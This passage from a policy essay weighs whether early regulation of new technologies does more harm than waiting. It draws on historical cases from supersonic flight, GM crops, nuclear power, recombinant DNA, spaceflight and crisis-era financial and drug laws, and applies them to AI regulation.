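Nobody has a good estimate of what the ban cost. The FAA expects its proposal to save about $2.4 million in permit processing, but that leaves out the aircraft companies never tried to build. Supersonic travel also faced other obstacles. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued the final rule, though they knew the agency had proposed it. Concorde also burned too much fuel to be a commercial success. The ban probably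 cost little while the only aircraft it affected was loud and uneconomic, and probably cost more once quieter designs became feasible.

The replacement may have the same weakness. *FAA拟解禁超音速客机* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports criticism from Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group. He objects that UN experts abandoned pressure as a measure in 2014 because it does not reflect how much a boom annoys people. The limit would also exclude aircraft such as NASA's experimental X-59, whose makers want to soften the boom to a quiet thump rather than keep it from reaching the ground. The FAA thinks that approach needs more research. It wrote almost the same about boomless flight in 1973, but this time a presidential order requires it to follow up with a permanent standard and a process for periodic review.

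### Europe's rules on genetically modified crops

Europe's crop rules fit the definition of premature regulation much better. In 1990 the European Community required developers to get consent before each release of a genetically modified organism. American shops did not sell genetically modified food until 1994, when a slow-ripening tomato went on sale. Lawmakers knew how scientists made such plants but had little experience of how the plants behaved in fields, so they used the way a plant was made as a proxy for how dangerous it was.

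Eleven years later they replaced the directive with a stricter one, which limited each consent to ten years and required developers to monitor their crops after sale. By then American farmers had been planting modified maize and soya for five years. European governments had stopped approving new crops in 1998, not long after the crisis over mad cow disease had damaged public trust in food regulators, and they did not resume until 2004. The rules thus became stricter as experience with the technology grew, which the distrust of European voters can explain but the drafters' ignorance in 1990 cannot.

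Europe's rules on genetically modified crops seem to have pushed some work abroad. BASF, the German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012 and blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, pooled 147 studies and found that, on average, the crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so these figures overstate what Europe gave up. The feared harm to health has not appeared. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food.

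The proxy failed when gene editing arrived. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, explain that CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, lets a breeder change a chosen point in a plant's genome. For decades, breeders had used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then kept the useful plants. The 2001 directive exempted those older methods because of their long safety record. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover gene editing. Breeders therefore needed full approval to make one precise change by gene editing, but not to seek the same change by irradiating seeds.

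The European Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and Parliament and the national governments adopted it on 17 June 2026. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports more than eight years of negotiation. The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Once officials verify that a category 1 plant is equivalent to one that could arise naturally or by conventional breeding, they will exempt it from the law on genetically modified organisms, according to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Category 2 plants stay under that law, as the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) confirms.

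The reform entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, sixteen years after scientists described CRISPR. Until then, the old law still covers every edited plant. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that even after that date, Europe will have no comparable route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

Inertia caused only part of the delay, since opponents of the reform had their own reasons for resisting it. Inf'OGM (2026), a French organisation critical of modified crops, describes the reform as deregulation of the vast majority of new modified organisms. The seed industry's patents were also in dispute almost to the end, and Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) reports that legislators rejected late amendments to restrict them. The cause of the delay makes little difference to the break-even condition,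 because a rule that voters continue to support against the scientific evidence has as low a chance of repeal, r, as one that everybody has forgotten.

### Nuclear power

The largest alleged harm comes from the overregulation of nuclear power. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that it "arguably" had disastrous economic and environmental consequences. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. Coal smoke does kill far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do. But it is less clear how much of the alleged harm regulators caused, and the timing of the regulation does not fit an argument against early rules at all.

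From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its early requirements were light by later standards. Utilities began ordering large reactors in quantity in the mid-1960s, and the rules grew while they were building them. In 1971 a federal court made the commission carry out full environmental reviews. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around the control cables, which disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator two months before the fire, later issued detailed rules on fire protection. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it ordered changes throughout the industry.

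Construction costs had begun rising well before the Three Mile Island accident. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that, among American reactors finished before the accident, those begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those begun in 1967, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident generally cost much more still.

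Regulation was clearly one cause of the rising cost of building nuclear plants. The physicist Bernard Cohen wrote in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel needed for a plant of a given size by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. Worse, regulators often changed the requirements after construction had begun, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest on their loans while they redid it. Interest rates were very high by 1980, so every month of delay was expensive.

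But regulation was only one cause of rising nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as engineering and the supervision of labour. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Workers on recent plants were also up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected. Some soft costs are a response to regulation, since inspections need supervisors and paperwork, so the effect of regulation can't be cleanly separated from the other causes.

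In South Korea, by contrast, Lovering and colleagues found that reactor construction costs fell over several decades, as a mostly state-owned industry built the same designs repeatedly. Korea also had safety regulation, though a 2012 scandal over forged certificates for reactor parts suggests that enforcement was not always strict. The Korean record makes it hard to blame the increase in American costs on the mere existence of safety rules.

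Regulation was costly for American nuclear builders, mostly because the rules came late and kept changing. Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of premature regulation. If officials had settled the main requirements before utilities ordered dozens of reactors, some of those requirements would have been wrong, but fewer half-built plants would have needed rebuilding.

### California's furniture test

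Manufacturers had recently begun filling sofas with polyurethane foam, which burns fast, when California introduced a test known as Technical Bulletin 117 in response in 1975. A piece of bare foam had to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. The rule did not mention chemicals, but adding flame retardants was the cheapest way to pass.

The test was a poor measure of fire safety because on a real sofa the fabric burns first, and by the time fire reaches the foam the flames are much larger than the one in the test. Many furniture fires start with a smouldering cigarette rather than an open flame. When staff at the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission burned furniture with treated and untreated foam, they found no practically significant difference in safety from open flames.

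Manufacturers did not want to make one sofa for California and another for everyone else. Dickinson and Frazier stress that people understood the harm to health only later. But as early as 1977, two years after the rule, the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned in *Science* that a flame retardant used in children's pyjamas might cause cancer. Zota and colleagues (2008) found that dust in California homes contained four to ten times as much of one group of retardants as dust elsewhere in the United States, and that Californians had nearly twice as much of it in their blood. Other studies have linked these chemicals to poorer development in children, though this does not prove that the chemicals caused it.

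The rule survived because the makers of flame retardants, whose market the state had created, had the money to defend it. They helped defeat several bills to change the test. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* revealed that they had funded a supposed citizens' group and that its star witness, a burns doctor, had told legislators about infants who did not exist. Governor Jerry Brown ordered a revision that year. The new standard tests whether a smouldering cigarette sets the covering alight, and manufacturers can pass it without retardants. In 2021 Congress made it the national standard, replacing a mistaken rule that had also spread across the country.

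Of the five cases, this one most clearly shows an early error creating a vested interest. Better knowledge of fire might have prevented the bad test, but better knowledge of the chemicals probably would not have, since that knowledge was growing from 1977 and the rule lasted another 36 years. A scheduled review that the industry could not block would have helped California more than a later start.

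### How such lists get made

The cases in these lists were chosen because the rules failed. Writers warning about haste don't look for early laws that caused no trouble, and historians have little to write about when a law works well. Dickinson and Frazier's other examples include environmental reviews that can cost up to $2 million each and excessive rules for early elevators. Like Winter and Bullock's cases of misspecified laws, these examples cannot show how often early rules fail.

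Early rules can seem to fail far more often than they do if writers mostly remember the failures. Suppose legislatures passed 100 early rules and 20 failed. If writers remember 90% of the failures and 5% of the successes, they will list 18 failures and 4 successes. A reader of that list would conclude that more than four in five early rules failed, when only one in five did. The numbers are invented, but any large difference in what people remember has a similar effect.

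Some early rules have been followed by good results. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when passenger airlines barely existed. It required licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, and the industry had asked for it because crashes were scaring customers away. Air travel then grew rapidly. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before they were a regular part of any army's arsenal, and the ban has largely held. Neither case proves that the rule caused the good result, since airlines might have grown anyway and perhaps few generals wanted the lasers. But critics of early rules seldom apply the same doubt to their own examples. The motor car and the supersonic airliner might have been slow to arrive without any law.

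Advocates of early action also have a list, with the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* collects dangers that governments were slow to act on, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. In a chapter of its second volume (2013), however, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four actually were.

In that count, Hansen and Tickner, who are sympathetic to precaution, asked whether the danger was real, which is a narrower question than whether a rule was premature. Traction engines did cause accidents, sonic booms did break windows and sofas did burn, yet all three rules were badly aimed or stayed in force too long. These cases therefore give little reason to lower p, the chance in the break-even condition that the danger is real, but they are a reason to worry about e, the chance that a rule is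 well aimed, and about how slowly governments correct one that isn't.

To estimate e, a researcher would have to choose which rules to study before knowing how they turned out. One way would be to compare every major law on a new technology that a legislature passed within, say, ten years of the first sale with laws passed after a longer wait, and see how each group fared. The five familiar cases would be a poor starting sample of early laws, because only the European crop rules and the supersonic ban clearly qualify.

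## Early rules that were loosened, and cases of deliberate waiting

The usual lists of bad early rules leave out an important case, the American restrictions on recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Scientists and officials imposed the restrictions in the 1970s, before anyone had shown that the research was dangerous, and began removing them less than three years after the federal guidelines came out.

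The United States has also deliberately waited to regulate some technologies. It largely held back from regulating the internet in the 1990s, and since 2004 Congress has barred most passenger safety rules for commercial spacecraft.

### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In 1971 a colleague warned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about an experiment he was planning with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The colleague feared putting genes from such a virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, as Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The worst possibility biologists discussed was an epidemic, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

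In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* says the first would give bacteria new kinds of drug resistance, and the second would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. The biologists had no evidence that either kind of experiment had hurt anyone.

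About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, on a scale from P1 to P4, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) notes that the rules bound only scientists with NIH money, but that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

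The guidelines needed revising within six months, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that E. coli K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

The revision took another two years. NIH had promised frequent changes but had set no procedure for making them, so opponents could challenge the way it made each one. NIH held hearings, wrote an environmental impact statement and defended two lawsuits. Fredrickson writes that the rules were "practically frozen" for about thirty months.

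The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments and set out how to change the rules again. NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director then decided whether to adopt it. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the precautions for work with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted that work altogether.

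In April 1981 the committee began to consider a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. It came from two biologists, one of whom had signed the 1974 letter. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a milder version, which kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### What made loosening possible

Congress never wrote the rules into law, though it came close. Members introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, including proposals for a total moratorium and for licensing laboratories. Two got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed, biologists would probably have needed another act of Congress to drop the precautions it required. But guidelines can also be hard to change, as the thirty months of deadlock show.

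The advisory committee had existed since October 1974, so its members already knew the subject when new results came in. Most were scientists, who stood to gain from looser rules. Critics would call a similar committee of AI developers regulatory capture. NIH dealt with the members' conflict of interest partly by adding 14 members in December 1978, including six who were not biologists.

The committee also had evidence about the risks. In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to share what they knew about the bacteria, and infectious disease experts came to agree that K-12 could not colonize a normal human gut. Laboratories soon completed more than 250 studies without a sign of harm. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into E. coli and giving the bacteria to mice. Their first results, published in 1979, showed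 no infections from the living bacteria.

One of the two lawsuits had tried to stop that experiment, and the rules also slowed such research. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Gans describes this problem, in which caution delays the evidence that would end it. However, the most useful evidence in 1977 came from specialists in infection, and NIH could have asked them before it issued the first guidelines.

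LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most, but he thinks the caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. The break-even condition supports his view. If officials are almost certain to drop a needless rule, the term (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C is close to zero, and acting early is better whenever p·e·d·H exceeds c, the cost of the rule in the first period. A small chance of an epidemic could therefore justify a delay of two or three years, even though the danger turned out not to be real.

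### Local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts

City governments behaved differently. In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university, held public hearings on it. According to the historian Robin Scheffler in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the city council then stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents to study the danger. In 1977, on the board's advice, it banned experiments that needed a P4 laboratory and made the NIH guidelines compulsory, with some additions. Until Harvard finished its new laboratory, some of its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or in New York.

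Some Californian biotechnology companies chose towns that looked unlikely to regulate them, but in 1980 Biogen, a new company founded by an international group of scientists, picked Cambridge for its American laboratory. According to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" there, while nearby towns were still uncertain. When Biogen applied, officials discovered that they had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules two years earlier. The company helped the city write new ones, which passed in April 1981. Its main demand was an annual inspection instead of an annual permit review, which could have closed a plant it had spent millions to build.

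Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting about the plan, the city considered banning the work, and the company gave up on the site. It settled in Cambridge in 1982.

Local rules spread as the federal ones loosened. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the rules helped by giving investors certainty. Harvard and MIT were probably a stronger attraction, since Biogen's scientists insisted on being close to the two universities. Still, the local rules didn't drive the industry out. They also show that rules can outlast the fear that prompted them because companies find them useful.

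### The learning period for spaceflight

In 2004, Congress gave the FAA power over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but barred the agency from using most of that power for eight years. During this "learning period," companies could try different designs, but they had to tell passengers in writing what the risks were and that the government had not certified the vehicle. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, set requirements for crews, and make rules in response to a serious injury or a near miss.

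The learning period was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, then several times by a few months, and in December 2024 to 1 January 2028. If it ends then, it will have lasted 23 years. These extensions were usually small parts of much larger bills. The May 2024 extension was part of a bill renewing the whole FAA, which passed the House by 387 votes to 26, according to SpaceNews.

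The safety record is short, but no tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial flight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). In 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA could have responded with a new rule but did not, and the accident investigators had not recommended one.

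The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) reports that the accident was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. Congress seems to have expected people to learn much faster. Companies made only 15 flights with people aboard between 2004 and 2020, and another 27 by mid-2024. Suborbital tourism then stopped again. Space Daily's *Space tourism briefly had two competing suborbital operators* (2026) reports that Blue Origin has paused its flights for at least two years and that Virgin Galactic does not expect to carry passengers before February 2027.

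#### Whether the waiting became sticky

An extension may be sensible if there is still little evidence. But Congress extended the period even though the FAA had told it in 2023 that the agency and the industry were ready for a new approach to safety. The RAND Corporation, which carried out the independent review Congress had asked for, had also recommended letting the period end.

The companies involved had become advocates for waiting. The spaceflight operators on an FAA advisory committee unanimously supported the learning period, and the committee wrote that the industry might not be ready for regulation for decades. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asks for at least eight more years. A bill that did not pass the U.S. Congress would have banned passenger safety rules until the FAA had met several conditions, such as deciding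 its earlier licence applications on time. In April 2025 an industry panel again found that it was too early to regulate.

Nobody had settled what would make the industry ready for regulation. In 2017 the FAA published a list of indicators, such as the number of operators and their progress on shared safety standards, but set no targets for them. Companies were also slow to write those standards, and RAND did not find that the learning period had helped. A company has little reason to write standards quickly when finishing them would strengthen the case for regulating it.

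The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* calls the learning period "a proven path forward" and credits it with tremendous growth. Most of that growth was in flights without people, which the ban didn't affect. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 112 such commercial space operations in 2023 and 12 with people aboard. NASA also imposed its own safety standards on the companies that carry its astronauts. The learning period has probably done little harm so far, but there is not much evidence that it did much good.

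### The internet in the 1990s

The first principle of the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, was that the private sector should lead. A year earlier, Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Supporters credit this approach with the success of American internet companies. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American lawmakers and judges cleared the way for them, while stricter rules on liability, copyright and privacy held back competitors in Europe and Asia. American companies also had a huge home market and plenty of venture capital, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Section 230 was also an early statute, older than Google or Facebook, so part of the success credited to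 waiting came from a lasting rule that Congress made early.

Critics say Congress waited too long to act on privacy and competition. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission studied a random sample of websites that collected personal data and found that only a fifth met its basic privacy standards even in part. It asked Congress to legislate, but the following year a new chairman said it was too soon, and Congress never passed a general privacy law. In 2020 the commission sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had allowed in 2012 and 2014. A judge ruled against the commission in 2025 because it had not shown that the company still had a monopoly. Critics can say the commission acted too late, but defenders of waiting can reply that TikTok had provided the competition in the meantime.

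Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the harm from this neglect is still growing. AI developers train their models on data from lightly regulated markets and sell them through the same few large companies, so a law that covered only frontier models would leave those problems in place.

A temporary policy of waiting also became permanent in the taxation of internet access. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

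### Which case AI resembles

| | Recombinant DNA | Passenger spaceflight | The early internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the policy | The director of NIH, advised by a committee | Congress | Mostly Congress |
| How fast evidence came | Within about three years, much of it from laboratories | 51 flights in 21 years | Over a decade or more, from use |
| Worst harm | An epidemic, which nobody could undo | Deaths of people on board | Gradual loss of privacy and competition, hard to reverse |
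| Spread beyond control | Possible, if an organism escaped | Very unlikely | Worldwide use, but companies could still change their services |

The worst harm people fear from AI is closest in size to what they feared from recombinant DNA in 1975. Waiting to regulate spaceflight had little downside because the people at risk were few and had agreed to it, whereas a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm many people who had not. Biologists became less worried about recombinant DNA because of particular facts about K-12, an E. coli strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, so that false alarm does not show that fears about AI are exaggerated.

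Whether AI could spread beyond control depends on how a developer releases it. A company can change or withdraw a model that stays on its own computers, as federal officials made Anthropic do with its newest models in June 2026. An open-weight model is more like an escaped microbe because the developer can't recall it, except that people copy it on purpose and it doesn't have to survive inside a human body.

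Evidence about AI arrives quickly, as it did for recombinant DNA, because developers can test a model in the laboratory before they release it. But a reassuring test of one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later, whereas a finding about E. coli K-12 applied to most recombinant DNA research because the strain changed little from year to year. Evidence about AI's effects on jobs or schools will probably come more slowly, as it did with the internet.

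AI differs most from recombinant DNA in who can change the rules. Only the legislature can change the definitions in California's law, although the European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold. Federal officials moved much faster in 2026, when, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, they lifted their own restrictions on Anthropic and similar pressure on OpenAI within weeks through informal negotiations. Those decisions were as flexible as the NIH guidelines but were made without a standing committee or public procedure.

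NIH could also enforce its guidelines without a statute because scientists who broke them risked losing their grants. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a federal agency has no comparable leverage over its developers. Congress would have to pass a law to give an expert body similar power over them.

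## Whether rules written later are better rules

The National Institutes of Health wrote better guidelines in 1979 than in 1976 because biologists had learned a lot in between. Advocates of waiting expect legislatures to improve in the same way, so that an AI law written in 2030 would be better targeted than one written in 2026. That depends largely on whether lawmakers study the subject calmly and act when they are ready, or put it off until a disaster forces them to pass something quickly.

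### What calm study produces

California had experts study AI regulation for a year before it passed SB 53. The bill was easier to pass than SB 1047 and cheaper to comply with, but the study did less to improve which models it covered. SB 53 kept the compute threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

Bank regulators took longer to write their rules, and the rules turned out worse. Basel II was an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold to cover losses. Negotiations began in 1998, without a crisis to hurry them, and ended in 2004. The agreement relied on banks' own ratings of their risks. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that the Basel rules made the crash of 2008 worse because they encouraged banks worldwide to hold the same mortgage investments. She blames political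 bargaining among governments and the difficulty of the task. Banks change their behaviour in response to a rule, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips, and even experts can't predict how.

Lobbyists also do well when the public isn't watching. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, describe how the energy company Enron won an exemption for energy derivatives in a 2000 law, shortly before the company collapsed. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic strict federal oversight of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had lobbied for the change, and both failed in 2023, partly for lack of oversight. *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that many crises are predictable and preventable, but that politics often stands in the way. Where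 politics is the obstacle, better information would not produce a better law.

Calm periods often produce no law at all. Gould and Van Loo blame this on the fact that a few companies bear the costs of a law while the public can't see its benefits, an imbalance that may also leave AI safety laws with few defenders. Even after the 2008 crash, the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed the Senate with exactly the 60 votes it needed.

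But Congress doesn't always need a crisis to pass financial laws. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Feinstein, 2021) studied seven major financial laws and found that close elections and a bank merger could also prompt Congress to act. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) found that the link with crises was strong for laws on securities, such as shares, and much weaker for banking laws.

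### Why laws written in a crisis may be worse

Romano thinks financial laws follow an "iron law" in which voters demand action after a crash, before anyone understands what went wrong. Legislators have no time to design a remedy, so they take proposals that campaigners had ready for other purposes. Some of these are bound to be mistakes, and they are hard to undo because passing an American law takes many steps. In The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, she writes that policymakers should wait until they know enough to choose wisely.

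One of her examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It required auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks without studying what it would cost companies of other kinds and sizes, and small companies found it very expensive. Congress didn't exempt the smallest ones until eight years later, in the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

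Dodd-Frank ran to 848 pages and called for 400 new rules from federal agencies, which had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. It did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Romano places at the centre of the crisis. According to Fortune's *What Dodd-Frank left unfinished in financial reform* (2015), many major provisions never had a proper public hearing, and the drafters did not use the same name throughout for the new consumer bureau. Yet Congress took 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed to pass the law. Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, complains that reform moved too slowly, leaving many of the conditions behind the crash in place more than six years later.

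Romano later found in *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that crisis banking laws often skip hearings and reach the House floor under rules that restrict amendments. Important banking laws from calmer times usually get an open debate or pass by unanimous agreement.

### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs gave a broader reason to fear crisis laws in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government expands during a war or a depression and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. American employers, for instance, began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do. Higgs also thought that people get used to the new powers and stop objecting to them.

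Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined whether banking regulation ratchets upward. She classed 10 of 25 important American banking laws as crisis laws because Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. The crisis laws averaged 1,220 restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", compared with 339 in the other laws. They were also more complex, with nearly three times as many conditional words, such as "if" and "unless". The volume of banking regulation rose over the century with only a few short dips.

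The economist Francesco Trebbi (2024) questions this evidence in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”* He points out that the United States had only three banking crises in the period, and that counting words can't reliably distinguish regulation from deregulation. Showing that crisis laws are badly designed would require comparing them with the right law, which nobody has identified. He adds that a crisis gives legislators strong new information, so a long and complicated law may mean they learned something. The sample also has only ten crisis laws, so one as long as Dodd-Frank can raise the average a good deal.

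International evidence suggests that tighter regulation is often temporary. *Financial Crises and Liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2019) examined financial rules in 94 countries between 1973 and 2015. Governments tightened their rules for about two years after a banking crisis and then began loosening them. Within a decade the rules were about as liberal as before the crisis. The study could not confirm this pattern for the European Union.

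John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, had described such a cycle and drawn the opposite lesson from Romano's. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, argues that only a crisis makes the public angry enough to defeat a well-organized industry, and that once the anger fades, the industry gets the new rules removed piece by piece. He admits that hurried laws can go too far. He thinks Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion limit was probably too low, but that the $250 billion limit that replaced it may be too high. Romano replies that trade unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby all the time, so business is not the only group with influence in calm periods.

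Neither view supports waiting for a disaster before legislating. The legislature will pass a poor law that lasts if Romano is right, or may pass a good one and then lose much of it if Coffee is right. Saka and colleagues' results favour Coffee on how long crisis rules last, but they measure the strictness of the rules, not their quality.

### The drug law that followed thalidomide

The American drug amendments of 1962 are better evidence in favor of crisis laws, though imperfect. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961. He mainly wanted to lower prices, but he also wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, says the original bill lacked enough support in the Senate.

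In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to clear thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for nausea. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress removed most of the price provisions from Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, strengthened the rest and passed it in October.

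The requirement for proof that drugs work fits Romano's description of an off-the-shelf proposal, because thalidomide did work as a sleeping pill but wasn't safe. However, Congress had already held more than two years of hearings on the proposal, so it could legislate within three months.

#### What the law improved

Critics say the law would not have stopped thalidomide. In a 2024 Cato Institute article, Charles Hooper and David Henderson quote two drug researchers who believe the drug would still have reached the market, because of the animals companies used for testing. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* explains that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

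One change in the 1962 drug amendments did address the thalidomide disaster. Before then, a company could freely give doctors an experimental drug as long as it labelled the drug as experimental. The American distributor of thalidomide had given it to more than a thousand doctors this way, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. The amendments put trials of experimental drugs under FDA supervision and generally required patients' consent. They also ended the rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

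The agency's review of older drugs suggests that the proof requirement was useful too. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

Kelsey's power to delay thalidomide came from a law passed after an earlier crisis. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The requirement was broad enough to cover thalidomide, which lawmakers knew nothing about in 1938.

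#### What it cost

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced about 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient. From 1963 to 1970, they introduced about 16 a year. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed the drop to the cost of complying with the 1962 drug amendments. He estimated that patients lost much more from good drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

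The law probably caused only part of the decline. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, where the rules were lighter. British patients did get many drugs sooner. American doctors waited until 1973 for approval to treat angina with propranolol, which British doctors had used since the mid-1960s. But Americans never got practolol, a similar drug. Its British maker withdrew the tablets in the 1970s after they damaged patients' eyes and abdomens.

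Hooper and Henderson go further than Peltzman, blaming the law for "six decades of lost lives" in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. Any count of those lives depends on how many useful drugs companies would otherwise have developed, which nobody can observe. It is easier to show that delay can be harmful. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds that approving vaccines faster in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

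Congress corrected the law slowly and only in part. In 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made approvals much faster. Companies must still prove that their drugs work, a requirement that has lasted 64 years, either because it is useful or because it is hard to remove. Peltzman's figures suggest that even a popular safety law can do more harm than good for a time, and that the people it harms may never know which medicine they missed.

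### Comparing an early rule with the likely late one

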